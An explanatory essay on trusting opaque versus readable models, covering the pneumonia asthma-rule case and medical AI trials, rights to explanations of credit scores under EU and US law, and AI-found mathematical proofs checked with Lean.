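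A fairer comparison uses the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, report that the neural network scored about 0.02 higher than logistic regression, a standard statistical method, on these records. On a second set, the neural network scored 0.86 and logistic regression scored 0.77.

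The second gap overstates how much accuracy is lost by using a model that people can read. In Cooper and colleagues' 2005 paper, which gives the same two scores, the rule-learning program scored 0.851, which was not statistically significantly different from the network's 0.863. Logistic regression also did worse with 1,601 training patients than with 1,200, so something had probably gone wrong with that particular model.

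### The asthma rule

On one set of records, the rule-learning program produced a rule that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. When the researchers asked the project's doctors about it, the doctors said they regarded asthma as a serious danger in pneumonia but thought the pattern was probably real. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana (2017) recalls them explaining that people with asthma notice breathing trouble early and seek help sooner, and that hospitals treat them aggressively, often in intensive care. The treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients.

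The researchers assumed that the neural network had learned the same pattern from the same data. They knew several ways to correct it, such as retraining the network without the asthma patients, but they decided not to use the network because they could not tell what else might need correcting. If doctors also treated pregnant women with special care, for example, the network might have learned that pregnancy was protective. Logistic regression had picked up the asthma pattern too, but the researchers could see the weight it gave asthma and change it.

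### Right as a prediction, wrong as a guide to treatment

An invented example shows how a correct risk estimate can be dangerous. A hospital admits 1,000 pneumonia patients and sends those with asthma straight to intensive care. A model trained on the hospital's records predicts exactly the risk observed in each group, so it is perfectly calibrated. The last column of the table shows something the hospital could not learn from its records.

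| Group | Patients | Care received | Deaths with that care | Model's stated risk | Deaths if all had stayed at home |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma | 100 | Intensive care | 4 | 4% | 20 |
| No asthma, younger | 400 | Ordinary ward | 8 | 2% | 10 |
| No asthma, older | 500 | Ordinary ward | 75 | 15% | 150 |

Suppose the hospital sends home everyone whose predicted risk is below 5%. This covers the first two groups, and the model predicts 12 deaths among them. But 30 die, because the 4% was the asthma patients' risk when treated in intensive care. Total deaths rise from 87 to 105. Sending home only the younger patients without asthma would have resulted in 89 deaths.

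The model estimates a patient's chance of dying with the usual care, r_usual. The decision to admit depends on how much hospital care reduces the chance of dying, r_home − r_usual. In the example, this reduction is 16 percentage points for the asthma patients, 15 for the older patients and half a point for the younger ones. The asthma patients therefore benefit most from admission, although the model's estimate of their risk is less than a third of its estimate for the older patients.

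Testing the model on more records from the same hospital would not expose the fault, and a repaired model would score worse. Only 4% of the asthma patients in such records died, so raising their predicted risk to 20% would worsen the Brier score for that group from 0.038 to 0.064.

Cooper and colleagues knew about this problem in 1997, though their paper does not mention the asthma rule. They explicitly assumed that a patient with a very low risk of dying in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. Ambrosino and colleagues gave the same warning.

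The data for the 2005 study included people treated at home, but that only partly solved the problem. The network recommended home treatment for 394 of the 686 test patients, and five of them (1.3%) died or had another grave outcome, such as a severe complication. Doctors had sent 280 home, and five of those (1.8%) had such an outcome. At least 114 of the network's 394 had been in hospital, and nobody knows how they would have done at home, so the comparison doesn't establish that the network could send more people home at no extra risk.

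The same prediction can be right for another purpose. Caruana points out that an insurer setting prices would want a model to count asthma as lowering the risk of death, because the insurer needs to predict what will happen to patients who receive the usual care.

### The case for using what works

Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in 2019 that doctors should not reject an accurate system just because nobody can explain it. People expect experts to give reasons, and structural engineers can because they understand very well what holds a bridge up. Doctors often have to work without that kind of understanding. They prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and it is still uncertain why lithium steadies mood. An experienced doctor's judgement about a particular patient is often as hard for anyone else to inspect as an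 AI system's reasoning.

London also thinks that plausible explanations have done harm. Surgeons long preferred to treat breast cancer by removing the whole breast and surrounding tissue, on the theory that taking out more tissue made the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was wrong. He concludes that preferring a readable model to a more accurate one can lead to deaths, and calls a blanket preference for readable models a "lethal prejudice". In *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) defend readable models against that charge.

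Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, apply computational reliabilism to medicine. On this view, a doctor can be justified in believing that a chemotherapy dose is right because it comes from a reliable program, even if nobody can follow the program's reasoning. Reliability here depends on expert knowledge and established research methods as well as test scores. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, gives the example of a program that predicts criminality from photographs of faces. It might do well on a test and still count as unreliable, because experts have good grounds for thinking faces do not indicate criminality. Durán and Jongsma add that being justified in believing an output does not by itself justify acting on it.

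This distinction fits the pneumonia case. A doctor could justifiably have believed that few patients with asthma would die under the usual care, but sending them home needed a further justification, which the network's record did not provide. London's examples lead to the same conclusion. Doctors gave people aspirin and saw that it worked, whereas the network had only predicted the outcomes of patients whose treatment it had not influenced. Neither argument supports using the network to decide admissions.

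Expert knowledge helps less with an opaque model, because experts can object to the asthma rule only if they find out about it. The researchers could have tested for the rule without reading the network, by changing the asthma entry from "no" to "yes" in the test patients' records and checking whether the predicted risk fell. Repeating this for all 46 items would have been easy, but there are 1,035 possible pairs of items, and doctors would have had to judge which of the many results were suspicious.

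### Would a trial have caught it?

The ideal experiment would randomly send some patients home and others to hospital, but this would be unethical because some of those sent home would be seriously ill. In 1997, Cooper and colleagues proposed randomising the doctors instead, giving only some of them access to the model. The researchers would test the doctors' decisions, rather than the model's predictions, by comparing how many patients each group sent home and how those patients did.

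A trial could have exposed the asthma problem, but only if the researchers had compared the patients with asthma separately. In the example above, using the model raises the overall death rate from 8.7% to 10.5%. A trial would need about 4,200 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. The difference among patients with asthma is much larger, so comparing only them would take about 60 in each group, which means enrolling about 600 patients of all kinds per group. Both figures would be higher in practice, since patients of the same doctor tend to have similar results. Of the 60 asthma patients sent home on the model's advice, about 12 would die instead of two or three. The project's doctors recognised the danger by reading one rule, before the model had affected any patients.

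A trial might also miss the fault because doctors corrected the model's mistakes. Most would probably ignore advice to send home a patient with asthma and pneumonia, so the model would appear safe. That result would be valid only for hospitals where doctors make the final decision.

Researchers have tested a readable rule for pneumonia in a trial of this general kind. Fine, Auble and colleagues (1997) built the rule from data on 14,199 hospital patients in *A Prediction Rule to Identify Low-Risk Patients with Community-Acquired Pneumonia*. It sorts people into five risk classes. In 2000 Thomas Marrie and colleagues reported a trial in 19 Canadian hospitals. Hospitals using a treatment plan based on the rule admitted 31% of low-risk patients, against 49% in the other hospitals, and their patients did no worse. The plan also standardised antibiotics and discharge, so the trial does not isolate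 the effect of the rule. The rule gives no points for asthma, but any doctor can see the omission and allow for it.

### Models that people can read

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, draws a stronger conclusion than the pneumonia researchers did. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she argues that people should build readable models instead of explaining opaque ones. An explanation that matched an opaque model in every case could replace it, while any other explanation is wrong for some patients, and a doctor cannot tell which. Rudin also denies that readable models are generally less accurate when the data consist of meaningful items such as age and blood pressure.

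Caruana and colleagues' 2015 paper supports her on that last point. They returned to the 14,199 patients with a type of model that adds up a separate score for each item in the record, plus scores for ten pairs of items. The total s gives the risk of death:

risk = 1 / (1 + exp(−s))

An average patient starts at about −2.2, a risk of 10%. A fever above 41.5°C adds about one point, bringing the total to −1.2 and the risk to 23%. Each score has its own graph, so a doctor can see how the risk changes with age or temperature and redraw a graph that looks wrong. The model's AUC was 0.858, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for a random forest, an opaque method that combines many decision trees.

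The graphs again showed asthma lowering the risk, and showed the same for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. Nobody had noticed those last two patterns in the 1990s, and the logistic regression model that the researchers preferred might have contained them too. The graphs also revealed that 91% of patients had a heart rate of zero in the data, which turned out to mean that it was normal or that nobody had recorded it.

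People can see which patterns a readable model uses, but not what causes them. The age graph jumps at 67 and again at 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement might explain the first jump and that doctors might treat patients over 85 differently, though they say the second jump could also be an error in the model. Anyone who redraws a graph is relying on a similar theory about causes. The doctors were probably right about asthma, but the surgeons who removed too much tissue were just as confident in their theory, so a corrected model needs a trial too.

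Rudin's argument is strongest for records like these, where each item already means something to a doctor. It is harder to apply to a mammogram, because a single pixel means nothing by itself and opaque networks have been very successful with images.

### Accurate programs and the people who use them

Buijsman argues against London that a program's output affects patients only through a doctor's decisions, and that a more accurate program may not improve those decisions. He cites an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job candidates with a program's help. Recruiters whose program was 85% accurate did worse than those whose program was 75% accurate, apparently because they made less effort. Buijsman also argues that people, including patients who want to contest a decision, need to know the reasons for an output to find and correct mistakes.

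He accepts that current explanation methods have mostly failed to help users. He also accepts that this part of his argument no longer counts against an opaque system if it produces better results in practice. He proposes keeping the program's output separate from the final decision. One system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, suggests which tests to run and leaves the diagnosis to doctors, who can then justify it with the test results. A pneumonia program might similarly recommend measuring a patient's blood oxygen instead of recommending discharge. This would make the asthma fault less dangerous but would not remove it, because the program might suggest fewer tests for patients it wrongly classified as low-risk.

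Another possibility is to explain the model's output after the fact, as financial firms can do for their models. HealthExec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'* reports an objection from Boris Babic and colleagues that such an explanation comes from a second, simpler model that only approximates the first. Suppose the neural network gives a 30-year-old with asthma a 4% risk of dying. The second model might attribute this to the patient's youth and normal blood pressure and leave out asthma. A doctor would find those reasons convincing and might be more willing to send the patient home than without an explanation. *Beyond Explainability* (Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel, 2025) describes a "white box paradox", in which explanations increase people's trust even in wrong recommendations.

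*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI*, an article in the *Hastings Center Report*, replies that even an approximation can help doctors understand how a system behaves and make better decisions with it. Researchers can measure whether it does so for a particular system. If the second model had listed asthma among the reasons for a low risk, that would have alerted the doctors just as the rule did. Blackman reviewed the arguments on both sides in 2025 and found a strong case against letting opaque systems act alone in medicine, but not against every use of them.

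### Trials of opaque systems

Breast cancer screening now provides the kind of evidence that London asks for. In the Swedish MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening with or without an AI program. Two radiologists read every mammogram in the group screened without AI. In the other group, the program scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read each mammogram, and a second read only those that scored 10.

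Veronica Hernström, Kristina Lång and colleagues reported in 2025 that screening with the program found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and reduced the number of readings by 44%. Finding more cancers is not always a benefit, because some would never have caused harm. The researchers therefore also counted the cancers found between screenings, many of which better screening might have caught. In 2026 they reported 1.55 of these per 1,000 women with the program and 1.76 without it. From this they could conclude that screening with the program was not meaningfully worse, but not that it was better.

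The researchers reached these results without having to explain any of the program's scores. They tested the whole procedure, including how radiologists responded to the program, and this answers much of Buijsman's objection for this use. The results do not show that the program could replace both radiologists, or that it would work equally well in a country that screens different women at different intervals.

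Regulators also ask for testing, though often for less than a randomised trial. Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel point to testing requirements in the EU's AI Act and in principles from the US Food and Drug Administration, whereas a British government white paper mentions explainability but not validity. They want independent bodies to test high-risk systems before and after release, and they warn that developers should not use good test results as an excuse for avoidable opacity. The value of such a test for the pneumonia model would have depended on what it measured, because the network would have passed another check of how well it predicted deaths.

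### When an update changes the answer

A trial tests one version of a program, and its developer may release others before the results appear. This happened in the MASAI trial, where women had their mammograms in 2021 and 2022 and newer versions were out by the time the main results were published. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) discusses what happens when a new version gives a different output for the same patient and the doctor cannot tell why. Doctors learn from experience when to rely on a system, and an update can make that experience misleading without their noticing.

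This can happen even when average accuracy improves. Suppose the old version is wrong about 100 of 1,000 patients. The new version corrects 60 of those errors but makes 40 new ones, so it is wrong about 80. A doctor who has learned to recognise the old version's typical mistakes will be unprepared for the 40 new errors, which affect patients the old version got right.

A model can also change because people acted on its advice. In the earlier example, the hospital sends home its patients with asthma, and 20% of them die. If the hospital retrains the model on that year's records, the new version will put their risk at 20%, and the hospital will return them to intensive care. Their death rate will fall to 4% again, the next version will put their risk at 4%, and the hospital will send them home again. Each version matches the records it was trained on. With a readable model, a doctor could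 compare the old and new asthma scores and see what had happened, but with an opaque one the doctor would see only that the advice changed from year to year.

Regulators have begun to control updates. The EU's AI Act requires a new assessment of a high-risk system if a change not foreseen in the original assessment affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Using a model to decide admissions when it was built to predict deaths could count as a change of purpose, even if nobody changed the software. In the United States, a manufacturer can submit a plan to the FDA that describes future changes and how it will test them. The FDA finalized its guidance on these plans in December 2024.

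Ferrario and Hatherley point out that many permitted changes can still affect how a doctor should use a system. They propose notifying each group of users only when a change passes a threshold that matters to their work, because telling doctors about every change would overwhelm them. A hospital's technicians might need to know about a new software component, while a doctor in the emergency department needs to know that the risk scores of patients with asthma have risen. Somebody must choose those thresholds and decide which patients to monitor separately. In the example, only one patient in ten has asthma, so a large change in their scores could easily go unnoticed in an average over all patients.

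## Credit scores and the legal duty to give reasons

A doctor who doubts a risk score can examine the patient, but a rejected loan applicant may see only the refusal. The output is the estimated probability that the applicant will default, and a lender can do good business with it as long as it is well calibrated. European and American law nevertheless entitles applicants to know why the lender refused them. Supervisors of trading firms, by contrast, mostly want the firms to be able to test and stop their models.

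### A phone contract for €10 a month

A mobile phone operator refused an Austrian woman, known in the case as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her not creditworthy enough. The dispute reached the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, whose judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) sets out what people can ask about such a score.

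CK relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to give her this information. The agency had already sent her a score and a statement that certain socio-demographic data had received equal weight, and it went to court, arguing that trade secrecy excused it from disclosing more. In October 2019 an Austrian federal court ruled that the information it had sent did not let her understand how the agency had arrived at the score.

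After CK won, the agency sent her no further information. The city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, nevertheless decided that the agency had already done enough. CK challenged that decision, and an administrative court in Vienna had to decide exactly what information the agency owed her.

The court appointed an expert, who said the agency should give CK the personal data that went into her score, the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned to her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The agency should also disclose the scores it had produced with the same formula in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

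The Vienna court wanted proof because the information CK had received showed that she had very good credit, yet the operator had relied on an assessment that she was unfit for a €10 contract. The court reasoned that the right to information would be useless if the agency could send people an inaccurate account of its scoring and nobody could check it. It asked the Court of Justice how much the agency had to disclose and whether trade secrets limited that duty.

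### Neither the bare score nor the whole formula

In an earlier case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that an agency can count as making a decision when it produces a credit score. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that producing the score is an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The ruling closed a gap in which the agency could say that its customer made the decision, and the customer could say that it did not know how the agency calculated the score.

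In CK's case, the Court of Justice of the European Union based what the right requires on its purpose. The GDPR lets people express their view of an automated decision and contest it, and they cannot do this properly without understanding the reasons for the decision. CK was therefore entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. A bare score is not enough because it does not show which data the agency used or how. The agency must explain the calculation even if it is complex.

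The Court also held that a complex formula, or a description of every step in the calculation, would not be concise or intelligible enough to count as an explanation. It suggested that the Vienna court might instead accept a statement of to what extent a change in the personal data would have led to a different result. This is only a suggestion, since the Court interprets EU law and leaves the national court to decide the dispute.

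CK may be unable to verify an explanation that she can understand, which is why the expert had asked for the formula. The Court only partly addressed this problem. CK can use a separate right of access to check that her personal data are correct and to obtain the credit profile that the agency gave the operator. If that profile differed from the score she received, the agency has to explain the difference. If the agency believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must show the material to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much CK may see. Austria could not keep a law that generally let trade secrets override the right of access.

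Less than two weeks after the judgment, the Austrian data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to tell the trade body for financial service providers about the ruling.

### Reasons for refusal in the United States

American lenders have had to explain refusals for much longer. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, cover refusals by people as well as by software. According to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB calls for increased specificity and accuracy on reasons for credit denials* (2023), lenders must give the principal reasons, which must be specific and "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". Regulation B expressly bars a lender from saying only that the applicant failed to reach its qualifying score.

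Lenders usually meet this duty with reason codes, short standard phrases such as "length of residence" that software attaches to a refusal. Under the official commentary on Regulation B, lenders must name the real factor even if its connection with creditworthiness is obscure, but they don't have to say how or why it counted against the applicant. The commentary gives the age of the applicant's car as an example. An applicant who reads "age of automobile" learns that the lender's model used this factor, but may have no idea why an old car should matter.

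The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, applied these rules to machine learning in two circulars. ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB to lenders* (2022) reported that in the first, the agency told lenders not to use complex algorithms that leave them unable to give specific and accurate reasons. The second, the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023–03* (2023), dealt with lenders that tick a reason on the agency's sample form that is not the real one.

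The CFPB withdrew both circulars in May 2025, along with 65 other guidance documents. In its Federal Register notice (2025), the agency gave general reasons, mainly that guidance should not add to firms' compliance costs and that it was reducing its enforcement to what the law requires. It did not identify a mistake in either circular.

The duty to give reasons still applies because it comes from the Act and Regulation B. The CFPB amended Regulation B, effective 21 July 2026. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists three changes, none of which concerns the statement of reasons. One removes the "effects test", under which a lender could be liable for a neutral-looking rule that put a protected group at a disadvantage. Applicants refused credit in 2026 are still entitled to the principal reasons, although the CFPB has said it will do less to enforce such rules.

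### The AI Act's right to an explanation

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act creates a second right to an explanation. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk AI system and the decision significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. According to Prighter's *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)*, that person can ask the organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. High-risk systems include those that assess people's creditworthiness.

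Article 86 applies only where no other EU law provides the right, so CK would still rely on the GDPR. Article 86 could help an applicant whose bank has an employee make the decision by weighing a score alongside other evidence, since the GDPR right may not cover that case.

The European consumer organisation BEUC wants the same standard under both laws. Its *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues that an explanation should let people recognise a breach of the AI Act, such as a lack of effective human oversight, so that they can complain. BEUC also wants organisations to provide explanations without being asked.

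It is unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. The AI Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, and the European Union's July amendments left Article 86 unchanged. But they postponed the rules that classify systems such as credit scoring as high-risk. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date. A lender could argue that Article 86 covers no credit-scoring systems until then, because none are classified as high-risk yet. An applicant could reply that the legislators would have postponed Article 86 too if they had wanted to delay it.

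Even after that date, the Act will cover a private lender's existing system only if its design changes significantly. A bank that installs a model in November 2027 and leaves its design unchanged may therefore never owe anyone an explanation under Article 86, though it could still owe one under the GDPR.

### One application and three answers

An invented application shows what each kind of answer tells a person. A lender predicts default from three inputs: the percentage of income that goes on debt payments (D), the number of missed payments in the past two years (M), and the number of years at the current address (Y). Its model calculates:

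s = −2.8 + 0.04D + 0.6M − 0.1Y

risk of default = 1 / (1 + exp(−s))

The applicant spends 40% of her income on debt payments, has one missed payment on record, and moved to her current address two years ago. Her total is −2.8 + 1.6 + 0.6 − 0.2 = −0.8, which means a 31% risk of default. The lender earns $250 on each repaid loan and loses $1,000 on each default, so it breaks even at a risk of 20% and refuses anyone above that. At 31%, it would lose an average of $137.50 per loan.

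If the lender tells her only the score, she learns that about 31 of every 100 applicants with that score would default, assuming the model is well calibrated. If she also knows the 20% limit, she can see how far she was from approval. But she does not learn whether the problem was her debts, the missed payment or her address.

She could learn this from ranked reasons, but the ranking depends on whom the lender compares her with. Under the commentary on Regulation B, lenders can use several methods, including comparing her with the average of all applicants or with the average of those who only just qualified. The table shows how much each input adds to her total under each comparison.

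| Input | Applicant | Average of all applicants | Added to her total | Average of those who just qualified | Added to her total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income spent on debt payments | 40% | 30% | 0.40 | 30% | 0.40 |
| Missed payments | 1 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.6 | 0.24 |
| Years at current address | 2 | 7 | 0.50 | 3 | 0.10 |

The first method ranks her short time at the address as the main reason for the refusal, while the second ranks it last and her debts first. Both rankings are accurate. With only three inputs, the lender could tell her all of them under either method, but the commentary advises lenders that more than four reasons are unlikely to help. If the model has 50 inputs, a lender following that advice may not mention her debts at all, depending on which method it uses.

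The third kind of answer is a counterfactual explanation, a statement of what change would have led to approval. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed giving people such statements in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), and the Court's suggestion in CK's case is similar. Here any one of three changes would have been enough:

- debt payments of 25% of her income instead of 40%
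- no missed payment
- eight years at her address instead of two

Each brings her total to −1.4 and her risk to 19.8%. All three statements are true, but not equally useful. She can pay off some debt, but waiting six years for her address to count in her favour makes little sense. If she did miss the payment 14 months ago, it will drop out of the two-year record in ten months, and she can apply again then. If she didn't, she knows which entry to dispute. A lender that mentioned only her address would have given her a true reason that barely helped her.

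Of the three answers, only the ranked reasons describe how the model weighed her application, and only relative to a comparison that somebody chose. The score is the model's result. The counterfactual describes what the model would do in one other case, which reveals almost nothing about its internal reasoning. Suppose a second lender automatically refuses everyone with a missed payment. It could also truthfully tell her that she would have qualified without one, but paying off debt would not improve her chances with that lender.

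This limitation is an advantage when the model is opaque. To check a counterfactual, the lender only has to change the input and run the model again. Ranking the reasons is harder when the effect of one input depends on the others, because the lender also needs a method for dividing the result among the inputs, and different methods can produce different rankings.

A counterfactual also doesn't guarantee that the applicant will be approved later, since the lender may change its model or its limit before she returns. It describes what would change the prediction, which may not affect her ability to repay. People who stay at one address for a long time may default less often because they have steadier jobs, in which case staying put would improve her score without making her any more likely to repay. The pneumonia model had the same limitation, since it could predict deaths without identifying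 what would prevent them.

This formula is short enough that she could check the lender's arithmetic on a calculator. The Court objected to complex formulas, and that objection makes sense for a model with hundreds of inputs. Even then, the formula could help an expert working for her, or the authority that examines a trade secret.

### Why an accurate score may not be enough

A model's risk estimate can be accurate on average for a group even when the data about some members are wrong. Suppose 100 applicants have the same record as the one in the example, but five of those records show a missed payment by mistake. Those five applicants have a 19.8% risk, and the other 95 have a risk of about 31.6%. The average is still 31%, so a calibration test would not detect the errors, even though the lender should have approved five of the people it refused. Each of the five could spot the mistake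 if the lender told them that a missed payment had counted against them.

Reasons given to individuals are less useful for exposing discrimination. The applicant cannot tell from her own letter, for example, whether the address rule mostly excludes recent immigrants. To find out, somebody would have to compare the outcomes of many applicants, and American lenders have less reason to do so now that the effects test has been removed.

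Reasons also help people improve their chances, but only when they concern something the applicant can change, such as her debts rather than her age. Lenders may worry that applicants will change whatever the model measures without becoming safer borrowers, for instance by moving a debt to a relative's name shortly before applying. That is a sensible ground for withholding some detail, but it does not justify failing to tell an applicant that a missed payment counted against her.

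A different argument is that people who exercise power over others owe them reasons even when nothing has gone wrong. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) defines legitimacy as the widespread belief among people subject to power that it is used rightfully. On this view, opacity damages legitimacy even when decisions are correct, because people who cannot tell why a system made a decision will experience it as arbitrary. The paper cites research by the psychologist Tom Tyler, which found that people are more willing to accept even unfavourable decisions when authorities give them reasons they can understand.

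Where explaining every output is impractical, Abiri would allow an organisation to publish the principles its system follows, send a short letter in plain language after important decisions, and let people ask for a review that addresses their objections. A lender could do all of this with an opaque model, but a letter without specific reasons would not satisfy Regulation B.

Because legitimacy in this sense depends on what people believe, a reassuring but false letter might produce it as well as an honest one. CK's case suggests that this risk is real, because the information she received apparently did not match the assessment the operator had used. The philosopher Seth Lazar, whom Abiri also cites, avoids this problem by treating explanation as a duty, which a false reason cannot fulfil even if it reassures people. He holds that those who run such systems owe people enough reasons for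 a reasonable person to judge whether the power over them is legitimate.

### Justified but unexplained

Some philosophers argued in April 2026 that a model can deserve trust without any explanation of its decisions, as long as its use is justifiable. They distinguish a motivating reason, which is the consideration somebody acted on, from a normative reason, which counts in favour of the action whether or not anybody acted on it. For example, a loan officer might turn a man down because of his accent, although his debts are so large that any careful lender would have refused him. The accent is the officer's motivating reason, and the debts are a normative reason for refusing him.

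According to this argument, a good explanation of a decision has to give motivating reasons. The usual software for explaining opaque models can't provide these because it only builds an approximation of the model afterwards. A justification needs only normative reasons, which people can provide. The lender in the example can show that its scores are well calibrated and that it would lose an average of $137.50 on loans scored at 31%. Those are good reasons to refuse such loans, and they would be just as good if nobody could say how the model arrived at 31%.

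This argument is persuasive about whether the lender should rely on the score, and it avoids the real danger that a lender will present a plausible guess about its model as the reason for a refusal. It is less persuasive about the lender's duty to the applicant. The man with the large debts has a fair complaint even though the refusal was justifiable, because the officer might have lent to someone with the same debts and a different accent. The law supports his complaint. Regulation B requires the lender to give the factors "actually considered or scored", and the Court of Justice requires it to explain the procedure "actually applied", so a lender cannot satisfy either requirement by finding a better reason afterwards.

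A defender of the argument could answer that a model has no prejudices to hide, and that a lender can test whether an input such as place of birth affects the score by changing it and running the model again. That would be a good test, and no one would need to follow the model's internal reasoning to run it. But it would show how the score changes when an input changes, which is the kind of information the Court suggested giving CK.

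The lender's justification also applies to everyone with a score of 31%, including the five people whose missed payment is a clerical error, and it gives those five no way to discover the error.

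## Machine-found proofs checked by computer

Unlike a lender's credit score, a mathematical proof contains all the evidence for its conclusion. Anyone who can follow the steps can check it, and so can a computer if the steps are small enough. In November 2026, mathematicians accepted two major theorems proved with AI, largely because computers had checked the proofs. One proof is a 60-page paper, and experts wrote their own account of it within days. The other is 17 million lines of code, and nobody yet understands all of it.

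### How a proof checker works

Lean is a programming language for writing theorems and proofs that a computer can check. Microsoft developed it in the early 2010s to verify software, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. The user writes a formal statement of the theorem and then a proof. A small program called the kernel checks each step of the proof against fixed logical rules. Other parts of Lean fill in routine steps, but the kernel checks those steps too, so a fault in those parts cannot make Lean accept a false theorem.

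One simple theorem is that the sum of two even numbers is even. Formally, if a = 2k and b = 2m for some whole numbers k and m, then there is a whole number n such that a + b = 2n. A proof has to supply n and justify every line.

| Line | Claim | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a = 2k | given |
| 2 | b = 2m | given |
| 3 | a + b = 2k + 2m | lines 1 and 2 |
| 4 | 2k + 2m = 2(k + m) | distributive law |
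| 5 | a + b = 2n, where n = k + m | lines 3 and 4 |

If someone proposed n = k × m instead, line 4 would have to read 2k + 2m = 2(k × m). No rule of arithmetic allows that, so the checker would reject the proof. The checker uses only the statement and the lines of the proof. Line 4 follows from the distributive law whether a mathematician worked out k + m or a language model guessed it.

A computer-checked proof can be trusted even if the system that found it is opaque and unreliable. If 999 of the system's 1,000 attempts are wrong, the checker rejects those, and the remaining proof is as good as any other. By contrast, a fund that tests 1,000 worthless trading signals will find some that pass by luck. An invalid proof can pass only if the checker has a fault. The proof checker Lean has had bugs, so programmers have written versions of its kernel in several languages, and a bug in one is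 unlikely to be in another.

Checking a proof can also be far easier than finding it. If a searcher could apply any of ten rules at each step, there would be 10^50 possible chains of 50 steps, but checking a finished chain takes only 50 steps. Complexity theorists study both the resources needed to solve a problem and those needed to verify a solution. Quanta Magazine (2020) describes the surprising result that a verifier who can question two provers separately can quickly check solutions to more problems than one who can question only a single prover.

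Some outputs are hard to check. A player can verify a claimed checkmate in two moves by going through the opponent's replies, but has no comparably short way to verify that Stockfish's choice in a quiet position is the best move.

### The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture

Quantum computers can solve some problems with exponentially fewer looks at the input than ordinary computers need. In the known examples, the input has a special structure that very few inputs have, such as a hidden repeating pattern. Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis made a conjecture about polynomials that, if true, would show that an exponential advantage on yes-or-no questions requires such structure.

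Consider a polynomial p whose inputs are bits (0 or 1) and whose value always lies between 0 and 1. The influence of a bit is the average, over all inputs, of the squared change in p when that bit is flipped. The conjecture was that if p has a low degree and its value varies a reasonable amount, at least one bit has a reasonable influence. Turturean (2026), in *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture*, proved that some bit always satisfies

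influence ≥ (v / d)⁷

where v is the variance of p and d is at least its degree. For example, let p be the average of 100 bits. Its degree is 1, its variance is 0.0025, and each bit has an influence of 0.0001. The theorem guarantees only about 6 × 10⁻¹⁹, but it gives a guarantee for every such polynomial, however complicated.

The link to quantum computing predates this result. If a quantum algorithm queries its input T times, its chance of outputting "yes" is a polynomial of degree at most 2T in the input bits. An ordinary computer can estimate that chance by reading the most influential bit, substituting its value into the polynomial, and repeating until the polynomial hardly varies. Turturean shows that this estimate can be within ε of the true chance on all but a fraction δ of inputs after reading at most (4T)⁸ / (ε¹⁴δ⁸) bits.

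For T = 10 and ε = δ = 0.1, the bound is about 6.6 × 10³⁴ looks, which is too large to be useful for planning a computation. It matters because doubling T multiplies it by only 256, and an exponential advantage would require much faster growth.

Turturean works at the startup Physical Superintelligence, where he built a research system around a non-public Anthropic model. Copies of the model searched the literature, proposed and tested ideas, and supervised one another. On the third day, they wrote a complete proof with an exponent of 22, where the theorem now has 7. After Lean had checked that version, the model lowered the exponent to 11 and then to 7, and Lean checked both improvements. A copy of the model also drafted the paper, which Turturean edited and takes responsibility for.

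Infobae's *Una startup dice que una IA inédita de Anthropic resolvió un problema* (2026) lists three limits of the computer check, as given in the project's documentation. A person must confirm that the Lean statement matches the published conjecture, no machine checked the English text of the paper, and one of the theorems relies on a result by other researchers that nobody had formalized.

The company shared the proof with four specialists before the announcement on 6 November. Their account, *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* (Blanc, Docter and colleagues, 2026), is dated four days later. It arranges the proof into four main steps and gives up some precision to make them easier to follow. They prepared it with help from Anthropic's public models.

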